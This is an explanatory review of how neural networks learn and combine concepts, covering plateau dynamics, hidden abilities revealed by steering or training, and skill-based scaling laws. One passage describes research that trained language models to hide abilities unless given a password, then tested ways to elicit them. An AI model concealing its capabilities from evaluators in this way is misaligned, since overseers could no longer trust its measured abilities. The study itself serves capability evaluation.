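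The formula also shows that diversity can make up for a weak signal. Raising *σ*<sub>1</sub> to about 1.23 would make the two rates equal, and Yang and colleagues saw the order reverse in experiments when they made the weaker concept more diverse. With so much scatter, though, some training points lie close to the test point, so it is hardly a new combination. For small *σ* the rate grows with the *square* of the signal, so doubling the signal should make learning four times as fast. Fitting a power to Park and colleagues' measurements of image networks would be a good test of the theory, but they don't do this.

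### Two layers produce a plateau

The one-layer network learns fastest at the very start, so it has nothing like a sudden onset. Yang and colleagues therefore analyse a network with two linear layers that share their weights, *W* = *UU*<sup>T</sup>. It can represent no more than a one-layer network in this task, but it learns differently. If we ignore the influence of the other weights for the moment, a diagonal weight follows

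$$\frac{dw}{dt}=2a_k\,w(1-w)$$

This is the logistic equation. The factor *w* comes from the second layer: the effect of changing one layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so when both are tiny, neither learns much. Starting from *w*<sub>0</sub>, the solution is

$$w(t)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{w_0}-1\right)e^{-2a_kt}}$$

and the weight reaches one half at *t* = ln(1/*w*<sub>0</sub> − 1)/(2*a*<sub>*k*</sub>). These are the times for the same two concepts:

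| Network | Concept | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Strong | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| One layer | Weak | 0.21 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Two layers, *w*<sub>0</sub> = 0.001 | Strong | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Two layers, *w*<sub>0</sub> = 0.001 | Weak | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| Two layers, *w*<sub>0</sub> = 0.000001 | Weak | 11.6 | 13.7 | 15.9 |

In the two-layer network, the weak concept stays below 10% until well after the network has learned the strong one. Making the starting weight a thousand times smaller doubles the wait, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 4.4 time units. The curve then looks more sudden, although the rise is no steeper.

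Logistic growth from a small start gives each concept its own plateau and rise. This explains why the last concept is learned quickly after a long delay, which the multiplication argument of Okawa and colleagues leaves open. It also replaces the turning time that Park and colleagues put in by hand, since the path turns when the weak concept leaves its plateau, at roughly ln(1/*w*<sub>0</sub>)/(2*a*<sub>1</sub>). Nobody knows what value of *w*<sub>0</sub> to use for a real image network, so the formula is more useful for explaining the delay than for predicting its length.

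### Why the test loss can rise in the middle

The weights that link different concepts make the path more complicated. In the example, write *u* for the diagonal weight of the weak concept, *v* for that of the strong one, and *c* for the cross weight between them. The test point is (1, 2), so the network's output for the weak concept is *u* + 2*c*, and it should be 1. With two concepts and no other dimensions, Yang and colleagues' equations give

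$$\frac{dc}{dt}\approx c\,(2.5-1.8\,u-3.3\,v)$$

All three weights start out tiny and grow exponentially, *v* at a rate of 4.0, *c* at 2.5 and *u* at 1.0. If *c* starts out positive, it raises the output for the weak concept, and the test loss falls. This happens because the strong concept is affecting the output for the weak one, although it looks as if the network is learning the new combination.

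Once *v* passes about 0.77, the bracket becomes negative and *c* shrinks. This reduces the training error, because the strong cluster lies at (0, 2) and the leak makes the output there wrong. The test point's earlier progress came from the leak, so its output now falls back towards that trained cluster and the test loss rises. Finally *u*, which has been growing slowly throughout, becomes large enough to raise the output for the weak concept to 1 without the leak, and the test loss falls to zero.

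Yang and colleagues call this swing-by dynamics. The training loss falls throughout, so an experimenter could not tell from it that the test loss was about to rise.

The middle rise does not always occur. A cross weight is as likely to start negative as positive, and a negative one produces no false progress that could later be lost. Yang and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in data with few dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the test loss of their deeper networks fell more slowly for a while but did not rise. One reason is that random starting weights in a wide two-layer network make the cross weights smaller than the diagonal ones, about eight times smaller at a width of 64. Yang and colleagues also produced test losses with three and four descents, but they had to choose the signals carefully and search for suitable seeds.

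The same mechanism can stop learning altogether. If a cross weight starts out too large, or the signals are too similar, the mechanism can push the weak concept's diagonal weight close to zero, leaving it almost nothing to grow from. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples with three concepts, the network learned to combine two and never learned the third.

### The check in an image generator

Yang and colleagues returned to the diffusion model and the coloured circles to test whether the same behaviour appears outside linear networks. They fixed the diameters at 70% and 30% of the image and varied the difference between the colours from 0.2 to 0.7. The path bent towards the concept with the stronger signal and ended at the small blue circle. Changing the colour contrast could reverse the order in which the concepts were learned. The squared distance from the correct point fell, rose and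 fell again, as in the linear theory, and the path slowed roughly exponentially towards the end.

The theory was meant to reproduce the order of learning, which Park and colleagues had already found in the same set-up. The rise in the middle was a new prediction, so it is stronger evidence for the theory, but it doesn't show that a cross weight is the cause. A network's early images might be so vague that the classifier puts them at (½, ½), where their squared distance from (1, 1) is 0.5. If the network then learns to draw small red circles, the distance rises to 1 before it falls to 0, even without a leak between the concepts. Looking for the leak inside the network would distinguish the two explanations.

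Work on image classifiers gives some independent support for the role of depth and small starting weights. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found that accuracy could rise early in training, drop substantially and recover much later. This happened in deep linear networks, in nonlinear networks on handwritten digits, and in a convolutional network on photographs. A one-layer linear network, trained directly, showed no such drop, and they proved that its training accuracy can never fall if the final solution classifies every example correctly.

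Yang and colleagues regard their effect as specific to combinations outside the training data, but Gusev and colleagues found the dip on the training examples too. The two findings are compatible because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. A network whose outputs are all tiny can rank them correctly while its loss has hardly changed. Then the strongest components grow much faster than the rest and outweigh them, so accuracy drops until the weaker ones catch up.

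### The optimiser and the image format matter too

Concept signal is a property of the data, but the order of learning also depends on the optimiser, the rule that uses the slope of the loss to update the weights. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that developers have used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, each in a time inversely proportional to its strength. A simplified version of Muon learns all components at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first, each after a time proportional to the square root of its strength. If one component is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time, while simplified Muon takes twice as long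 to learn it.

Losing the one-by-one order can hurt generalisation. In one of their tasks, seven sources of input connect to seven destinations through a shared layer, and the networks train on only 14 of the 49 pairings. Networks trained with gradient descent learned the common rule and gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairings. Those trained with simplified Muon learned the training pairings equally well but failed on most of the rest. Park and colleagues found that concept signal also governed the order of learning with variants of Adam, the most common optimiser, so its influence isn't confined to plain gradient descent. But a forecast for a new model would have to account for the optimiser.

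How a network represents images also matters. Farid and colleagues compared generators that predict continuous values with one that chooses from a fixed list of codes for image patches. On the same data, the generator with discrete codes was much worse at unseen combinations. They also trained one continuous generator on images from two compression programs. It succeeded with both, but the rise was gradual with one and more abrupt with the other, so a preprocessing step can account for some of an ability's suddenness.

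### What linear networks leave out

Theorists study deep linear networks because they isolate the effect of depth. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that such a network can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has, but that even one hidden layer dramatically changes how it learns. In these networks, the plateaus followed by sharp drops are well supported by proofs. Proofs for nonlinear networks are much more limited. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), they exist for some two-layer networks on particular data, but the full course of training in deeper networks remains an open problem. Yang and colleagues, however, found similar paths in experiments with two-layer nonlinear networks.

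The identity-mapping task also takes for granted that a network that has learned each concept can combine them, which is the hardest part to explain. A linear network that returns (1, 0) and (0, 2) correctly must also return their sum, (1, 2), correctly. It will therefore succeed on the new combination once it has learned each concept, and only the timing remains to be explained. A nonlinear network, however, can fit large red, large blue and small red circles perfectly and still draw a small red circle when prompted for a small blue one. The theory therefore explains the order, the delay and the detour much better than it explains why an image generator combines concepts at all.

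The task also has no separate prompt, since the input already represents each concept on its own axis. An image generator first has to turn its prompt into an internal code, and it may learn to draw small blue circles before it learns to produce the right code for them.

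## Can a model have an ability before prompts reveal it?

A language model can do poorly on a test because of how it is prompted, even when it has the ability being tested. Park and colleagues recall that several models scored poorly on some BIG-Bench tasks until researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning, which raised the scores sharply. The weights were the same in both tests, so the new prompts drew on something the models had already learned.

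Researchers have looked for a similar gap between having an ability and showing it in models partway through training. With toy image generators, they alter a saved checkpoint's prompt or internal activity. With language models, they usually train the checkpoint a little further and measure how much it improves.

### Small blue circles, 2,000 steps early

Park and colleagues used five seeds for their circle experiment, in which small blue circles are the unseen combination. With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others failed. The researchers then tried two other methods on the saved checkpoints.

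One was overprompting, which exaggerates the colour in the prompt. In their example, the ordinary code for blue has red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and the strongest exaggerated code is (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), far outside the training range. The other was steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it runs. A part of the network called the embedding module turns the prompt into a list of numbers, *h*. Park and colleagues find the component of *h* that points towards vivid blue and the component that points towards large, and compute

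$$h' = h+\alpha\,h_{\text{blue}}-\beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

Setting *α* to 4, its highest value, makes the blue component five times as strong, and setting *β* to 1 removes the large component. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Both methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about step 6,000, close to where the path in concept space turns. Park and colleagues conclude that the network learns in two phases, first becoming able to combine the concepts and later learning to connect ordinary prompts to that ability.

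To find out what changes in the second phase, they put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. For some seeds, these checkpoints could then draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts, starting at about the point in training where the other two methods began to work. For other seeds the transplant did not help, perhaps because the final module had not learned to handle ordinary prompts either. Where it succeeded, the part of the network that draws must have been ready by about step 6,000. But the transplanted module contains thousands of steps of later learning, so the earlier checkpoint did not have the whole ability. The same limitation applies to copying attention patterns from later checkpoints of a language model into earlier ones.

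### Could the intervention supply the ability?

If experimenters could set every number inside a network, they could dictate the image pixel by pixel, and a correct image would tell us nothing about what the network had learned. The interventions here are much weaker and mostly repeat what the prompt already specifies, that the circle should be blue and small. But Park and colleagues did tune them. They tried 16 combinations of *α* and *β*, and for overprompting they report the best of five colour codes, while they gave the ordinary prompt one attempt. Choosing among 16 settings adds at most four bits of information, which is far too little to account for the ability to draw a circle, but it could make the ability seem to arrive somewhat earlier.

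Park and colleagues' main reply to the objection is that the same interventions fail before the turn. If steering alone created the combination, it should also work at step 2,000. They found that classifier-free guidance also helped only after the turn. This common technique computes the network's prediction with and without the description and exaggerates the difference.

So something in the network changes near step 6,000, but the network may not gain a complete ability at that point. Suppose the prompt for a small blue circle shifts the colour only part of the way from red to blue, and the classifier labels the circle blue once its colour passes the midpoint. An ordinary prompt then succeeds when the network covers half the distance. The strongest exaggerated code specifies a shift 2.75 times as large. If the network responds in proportion, this code succeeds as soon as an ordinary prompt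 would cover 18% of the distance. Before the change near step 6,000, the response is close to zero, so even the exaggerated code fails.

The two-layer linear network of Yang and colleagues behaves this way. With a starting weight of 0.001, a concept's weight takes 78% as long to pass 18% as it does to reach 50%. The observed ratio, 6,000 steps to 8,000, is 75%. The close match is partly luck, because nobody knows the right starting weight for an image generator. Still, the network shows that one continuous process can produce the delay without a separate phase for connecting prompts to the ability.

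The turn also appears in images drawn from *ordinary* prompts, since the path in concept space is measured from those images. The ability is therefore not completely hidden at that point. A continuous measure of colour already detects the change, although all-or-nothing accuracy does not. Measuring the colour of ordinarily prompted circles between steps 6,000 and 8,000 could help determine whether the capability is hidden or only half-learned. If the circles turn steadily bluer, overprompting is amplifying a half-learned response, but if they stay red and then switch, the case for a hidden capability is stronger.

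Park and colleagues go further and propose that before the turn, no way of prompting can produce the right image. They tested this on only one kind of circle not seen in training, with a handful of seeds and a few interventions, all of which either exaggerated the prompt or shifted the model's activity in a straight line. A different intervention might have worked earlier.

### When ordinary prompts never catch up

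In some of their experiments, including the test with masked colour words, the gap did not close. At 50% masking, where three of five networks had failed to draw a blue triangle from ordinary prompts, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. Amplification could explain this too, because the halfway colour that Park and colleagues' equation gives for 50% masking would lie at a classifier's decision boundary. Some networks would fall on either side of it, and an exaggerated code would push them all to the blue side.

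Another test used CelebA photographs, with gender and hats as the concepts and women with hats as the unseen combination. Ordinary prompts never produced women with hats reliably in 2 million training steps, and the images ended up close to those of women without hats. With steering, accuracy began to rise near step 500,000. Someone who tested this model only with ordinary prompts would have concluded at every checkpoint that it could not draw a woman in a hat. The result covers only one combination, but photographs are closer to real use than the circles are. Park and colleagues also found that exaggerated prompts helped Stable Diffusion 1.4 with unusual combinations, though they present this only as a proof of concept.

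### Steering can miss an ability that is there

Steering works only if the network has learned to represent the concept as a usable direction in its activity. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) tested checkpoints of Crystal, an openly released language model, and found that prompting could make the model express anger earlier in training than steering could. This is the reverse of the order in the circle experiment, and it means that a failed attempt at steering is poor evidence that an ability is absent.

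The surest way to compare methods for revealing hidden abilities is to use models whose abilities the researchers hid themselves. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring them out without it. According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning worked best, putting examples in the prompt worked fairly well, and steering was not effective. A model trained to conceal an ability may differ from one that has not learned to show it in response to ordinary prompts, but the results are still a good reason to use training to test language models for hidden abilities.

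### Two checkpoints with the same score

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* using OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model with public checkpoints. Its developers pretrained it on 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text, and then gave it a shorter stage of mid-training on selected, more task-focused data. Mao and colleagues tested 37 checkpoints on 200 arithmetic word problems they generated from templates.

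They then gave each checkpoint the same reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. At each of 500 updates, the model wrote four answers to one problem, and a program rewarded each answer with 1 or 0 depending on its final number. The update made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The model never received a worked solution. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen.

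| Tokens of pretraining | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5% | 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% |
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 3.5%, 4.5%, 4.5%, 8.5% |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 16.5%, 19.5%, 33.5%, 55% |
| 3,896 billion | 2.5% | 61.5%, 87%, 89%, 90.5% |

The second and third checkpoints had the same score, but the worst run from the third ended at almost twice the accuracy of the best run from the second. From 462 billion tokens to the end of pretraining, accuracy before reinforcement learning stayed between 1% and 9%, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no progress. The accuracy that reinforcement learning could reach rose to about 90%, although unevenly. The best of four runs reached 72.5% from the checkpoint at 1,259 billion tokens but only 19.5% from the one at 1,469 billion.

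Mao and colleagues call this quantity reachability. It is the highest performance one can expect from a checkpoint given a set of permitted training methods and a budget, and they stress that it depends on both. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found reinforcement learning effective on GSM8K, a standard set of arithmetic word problems, after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining, whereas OLMo-2 gained almost nothing at 34 billion. The gain also depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, the same training raised OLMo-2's score from 3% to about 97% on looking up invented facts in the prompt but had little effect on arithmetic.

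The scores before training may be misleading because some checkpoints answer a problem and then continue with an invented one, and the scoring program may pick up a number from the continuation. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the next "Question:", the checkpoint from the end of pretraining got 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Much of its apparent improvement may therefore come from learning to stop after its answer. The two checkpoints at 3.5% could also have differed more than their scores suggest. Mao and colleagues note that they matched only the scores on each model's single top answer, not how often each would succeed over many attempts.

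The early checkpoint's failure is also ambiguous. At 34 billion tokens, it may have gained nothing because it produced hardly any right answers to reward. In this kind of training, a model learns only from groups of sampled answers that include both right and wrong ones. If 0.5% of its answers are right, about 2% of groups contain a right one, so it can learn from roughly 10 of the 500 updates. If 3.5% are right, that rises to 13% of groups, or 66 updates.

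### Rewards from a coin toss

Rewarding a model for correct answers can teach it a new ability as well as reveal one it already has. Mao and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with rewards decided by a coin toss. They prove that these rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Two training runs with the same random numbers but different answer checkers are identical, because the training never uses the checker.

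Random rewards still change the model. Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 make the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely. The opposite rewards, 0, 1, 0, 1, are equally probable and push the model the other way, so the average push is zero. But in any one run the pushes don't cancel exactly, and the model drifts in a direction that depends on the kinds of answer it tends to write. If one of its habits is a good way of solving problems, chance may strengthen or weaken it.

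Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages by comparing the two kinds of reward:

| Stage | Example checkpoint | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

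The evidence for the autodidactic stage is the weakest. Its average gain of 26.8 points comes from four of eight runs, which climbed from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Random rewards added more than ten points on average at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints, and at four the average run ended below its starting score. Something did change in mid-training, since 15 of 96 random-reward runs finished at 50% or higher, compared with none of 200 during pretraining. But the mid-training data included problems in the style of GSM8K, so the model may have responded differently because it had been trained on this kind of task.

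In another control, Mao and colleagues removed the arithmetic from the reinforcement learning. They started from the last mid-training checkpoint, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and replaced each problem with random tokens. Rewards were again decided by coin toss. The best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

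Random tokens with random rewards can hardly teach a model arithmetic, and picking the best of 32 runs by test score adds at most five bits of information. The successful runs must therefore have drawn heavily on what the model had already learned. But only four runs gained more than ten points, and the average fell to 17.5%. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be superficial, such as a better way of writing answers, and that their proof does not show the complete ability existed beforehand.

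One experiment tested whether later checkpoints improve under random rewards only because they write better answers. The last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint were trained on the same answers, with the same coin tosses deciding the rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, 4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of answers and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. But the runs varied so much that only one of six planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and it measured the size of the changes regardless of direction. The evidence that the later checkpoint responds more strongly to training is therefore better than the evidence that it reliably improves more.

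### How much information does it take?

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has. Researchers sometimes fine-tune current models for a different purpose, to forecast what later models will do. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much useful information a model has to absorb from its training examples. If the amount is tiny, the model probably already had the ability.

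Their measure starts from the fact that loss can be read as a code length. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 1/4, someone who shares the model needs log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits to communicate that label. Suppose that training uses *n* examples in turn, and let *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> be the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it. With *L*<sub>test</sub> as the final model's average loss on new examples, the excess description length is

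$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

It adds up how much worse the model predicted during training than it does at the end.

Two models could both start with a loss of 2 bits per example, the level of guessing among four options, and finish at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. Suppose the first drops to 0.1 right after the first example, which gives it an EDL of 1.9 bits, while the second improves in a straight line over all 1,000 and has an EDL of about 950 bits. Tests before and after training would give identical results for both models, but the second needed 500 times as much information.

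Donoway and colleagues use small theoretical cases to explain the difference. A prompt such as "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", for "2 × 2" or for a description of the question. A model that can already produce all of these needs perhaps one example to identify which one is wanted. Another task may combine several concepts that are new to the model, which can't generalise until it has learned them all. If ten such concepts are equally common, it takes about 29 examples on average to encounter each at least once. The information gained per example rises as the last concepts appear, so the model makes its most useful progress late in training, as in the experiments where one slowly learned concept delays a combination.

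Learning the answer format can also cause a quick early improvement, so a model that has only learned where to put its answer may seem to have had a hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens. This effect can be large, as with the OLMo-2 checkpoint whose score rose from 2.5% to 41.5% under a different scoring rule. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so a comparison is meaningful only if both models use the same one.

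Experimental results are consistent with a large difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of parameters that training could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A hundred 32-bit parameters hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a few lines of text, which leaves little room for a new skill. Recovering 95% of the improvement took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. That is still a tiny fraction of a language model, but that many parameters can hold tens of kilobytes, which could include a good deal of new information.

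*Bits That Count* (2026) measures how much information it takes to elicit an ability and reports that this is orders of magnitude less than it takes to teach a comparable one, in many cases a few bits from one example. Its controlled experiments vary whether the model has relevant prior knowledge, and they link this difference to that knowledge. This is the most useful evidence of the three works, because a small number of bits is hard to interpret without knowing how many a model that lacks the ability would need.

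### Telling a hidden ability from a quickly learned one

If a model succeeds at a task after an intervention that leaves its weights unchanged, such as steering, those weights were already sufficient with that intervention. Success after further training shows that the new weights are sufficient, but the old ones may have contained anything from the whole skill to a good starting point for learning it.

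| Method | What changes | What the experimenter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Overprompting | The prompt | A stronger request, and a choice among five codes |
| Steering | Internal activity | Directions for two concepts, and a choice among 16 strengths |
| Transplanted module | Some of the weights | Learning from later in the same run |
| Training with correct rewards | Added weights | Problems, and a verdict on each of 2,000 answers |
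| Training with random rewards | Added weights | Problems or an instruction, with no verdicts |

The 2,000 verdicts amount to at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. The last pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2 benefited substantially from them and the checkpoint at 34 billion tokens did not, so most of what made the difference must have come from pretraining. We can't tell from the scores alone whether pretraining had produced a nearly finished method for arithmetic or a set of parts that were quick to assemble.

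There may sometimes be no sharp line between having an ability and lacking it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess and found that reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, while on hard puzzles it made correct moves that had been nearly absent more likely. A move with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would usually be missed in an ordinary test, but the model would have a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Whether to call this a hidden ability depends on how many attempts one allows.

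*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning may need only a little pretraining exposure to a new context to carry a skill over to it. On artificial reasoning tasks, it failed when pretraining included almost no examples of the new context, but succeeded when they made up slightly more than 1% of the data. The researchers controlled the pretraining data, so they could vary what the model started with, which is impossible with a finished commercial model.

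That kind of control is the best way to tell the two explanations apart. An experimenter could train a second network on the same data with the relevant concept removed, then give both networks the same intervention or few examples. If both succeed equally fast, the intervention or examples taught the skill, but if only the original succeeds, its earlier training supplied something the skill required.

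Fine-tuning can help test whether a model already had a hidden ability, but the training examples should cover only part of the task. For instance, one could fine-tune an image generator to respond to "blue" using only large circles, then ask for small blue triangles. If it produced them, that would suggest the network could already combine the concepts, since the new examples could not have taught that combination. If it improved only on the kinds of object in the new examples, it more likely learned to produce them during fine-tuning.

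## How can total loss fall smoothly while single skills jump?

A language model's overall loss is an average over all tokens, so a jump in one skill barely changes it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens by 4. The overall loss then falls by only 0.00004, even if the model acquires the skill in a single step. If the model acquires many thousands of skills at different times, these small drops add up to a smooth decline.

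*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that steps can add up to any curve that only falls. The shape of the total decline is therefore weak evidence about the individual steps. To explain why language models' loss follows a power law in particular, a theory has to specify how common the skills are and in what order a network learns them.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call the skills quanta, because they assume that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. They also assume that a network learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. If each token depends on only one skill, the share of tokens that depend on the *k*th skill is

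$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where *ζ*(*α* + 1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from *b* to *a*. A network with the first *n* skills still has the higher loss on all the other tokens, so

$$L_n-a=(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx\frac{b-a}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk=\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

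The loss above the floor *a* is therefore a power law in the number of skills. With *α* = 1 and *b* − *a* = 1, the shares are 0.608/*k*², and the sum gives these values:

| Skills the network has | Loss above the floor | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 8.7% |
| 20 | 0.030 | 4.6% |
| 40 | 0.015 | 2.4% |
| 80 | 0.0076 | 1.2% |

Each doubling of the number of skills learned roughly halves the loss. Each new skill also removes a smaller fraction of the remaining loss, so the curve looks smoother as the loss falls.

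To connect skills with resources, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills a network can learn is then proportional to its size, and the loss falls as a power of size with exponent *α*. For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill. The rarest skill it can learn from *D* examples has a frequency proportional to 1/*D*, so *n* grows like *D*<sup>1/(*α*+1)</sup> and the loss falls with exponent *α*/(*α* + 1). They derive the same exponent for training steps by assuming that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. With *α* = 1, halving the loss above the floor would take twice as many parameters or four times as much data.

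They tested the model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether three specific bits in a string of 100 contain an odd number of ones, and extra bits indicate which subtask to solve. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, while the average loss fell roughly as a power law. This confirms that the mechanism can work, but the task makes jumps likely. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help a network guess the answer, so partial progress barely lowers the loss.

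The exponents fit less well. With *α* = 0.4, the exponent for loss against training steps should have been 0.29, but it was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to rare subtasks, which the network learned sooner than they had expected. That can explain only part of the gap, because the learning times they report imply an exponent of 0.35. The finite list of subtasks probably contributes too, since the loss falls faster than the formula predicts when few subtasks are left. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent, and proposes a "Domino" model in which the exponents for steps and parameters are equal.

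### Looking for the steps in language models

The 2023 language-model experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that those tokens depend on several skills. They had only one seed per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

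"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how the smallest model's parameters would need to change to predict each one better. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell as a power law with exponent 1.24, while the loss curve had implied 1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and calls the two values compatible. But the difference has a large effect on scaling. If *α* were 0.24 instead of 0.08, halving the loss would take about 18 times as many skills instead of more than 4,000 times as many.

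Wang and colleagues have since provided much stronger evidence. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and found that the same token's loss dropped at about the same time in independent runs. They then replaced every token's curve with one average shape, keeping only the time at which each drop occurred. The sum of these curves still closely matched the rate at which the total loss fell, whether they plotted it against training time, data or model size. The substitution makes the test informative, because adding up each token's own well-fitted curve would give roughly the right total anyway.

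Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to speed up training. From step 2,000, they gave more weight to text whose tokens a model typically learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

Even the loss on a single token can hide a jump, because a token is not the same thing as a skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the output digits by their loss curves, the groups separated digits by position but not by whether they required carrying a one. At most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. They then divided each change in loss among the directions in which the network's weights had moved, and 97% of the digits in one of the resulting groups involved a carry. Many groups had sudden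 drops while the ordinary loss was flat.

One can split a smooth curve into jumpy parts in many ways, so this result depends on whether the parts correspond to something real. The part for carrying clearly corresponds to a real skill. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical constructions, but the researchers had to choose some labels by inspection. They have not tried the method on large models, where it would take a lot of compute.

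Liu and colleagues criticise the quantization model for leaving out composition, since it treats skills as independent contributions that add up. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that skills may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. Researchers still use the model as a simple starting point. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses it to argue that a more expressive architecture can learn more skills with the same number of parameters and tokens.

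### A formula for each skill's curve

The quantization model assumes that each skill arrives in one step. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the curve instead, for the same kind of odd-or-even task. Their mathematical model contains a ready-made function for every skill and only has to learn how strongly to use it. The strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, so it follows a logistic curve, like the weights of the two-layer linear networks discussed earlier. Nam and colleagues note that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had studied a similar model in work on linear neural networks. Skill *k* reaches half of its final strength at

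$$t_k=\frac{\ln(1/r_0-1)}{2c\,p_k}$$

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the starting strength as a fraction of the final one, and *c* is a constant that includes the learning rate. This time is proportional to *k*<sup>*α*+1</sup>. With *α* = 0.6, the second skill should arrive about 3 times as late as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as late.

A real network has to discover the functions, which takes longer. Nam and colleagues trained a network on one skill, found that it learned 22 times more slowly than the formula predicted, and adjusted *c* accordingly. Without further fitting, the formula predicted when a network trained on five skills would begin to learn each one. Similar adjustments worked for the amount of data and the width of the network. Each skill took about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. In a transformer, the onset times also grew like *k*<sup>*α*+1</sup>.

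Predictions of timing like this are rare in this field. This one was possible because the researchers knew every skill and its frequency, and because no input needed more than one skill. The formula was less accurate about the end of learning, which took longer in the network than predicted because neurons contributed at different speeds.

### From falling loss to combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) instead take the smooth scaling law as given and work out what it implies about skills. They use a bipartite graph that links each piece of text to the *k* skills a reader needs to understand it.

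They assume that a model's mistakes on simple multiple-choice questions about a text closely track its excess loss, the part that doesn't come from the natural unpredictability of language. For instance, take a sentence about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on the question of who "they" are, and all of it is excess because a human reader knows the answer.

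Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share *θ* of the texts. The mistakes could be concentrated on a few skills, so Arora and Goyal allow them to fall on the worst possible set of texts. Their key assumption is that each text combines *k* skills at random. A mistake that counts against one skill then also counts against *k* − 1 random others, which makes it hard for the mistakes to concentrate on a large group of skills.

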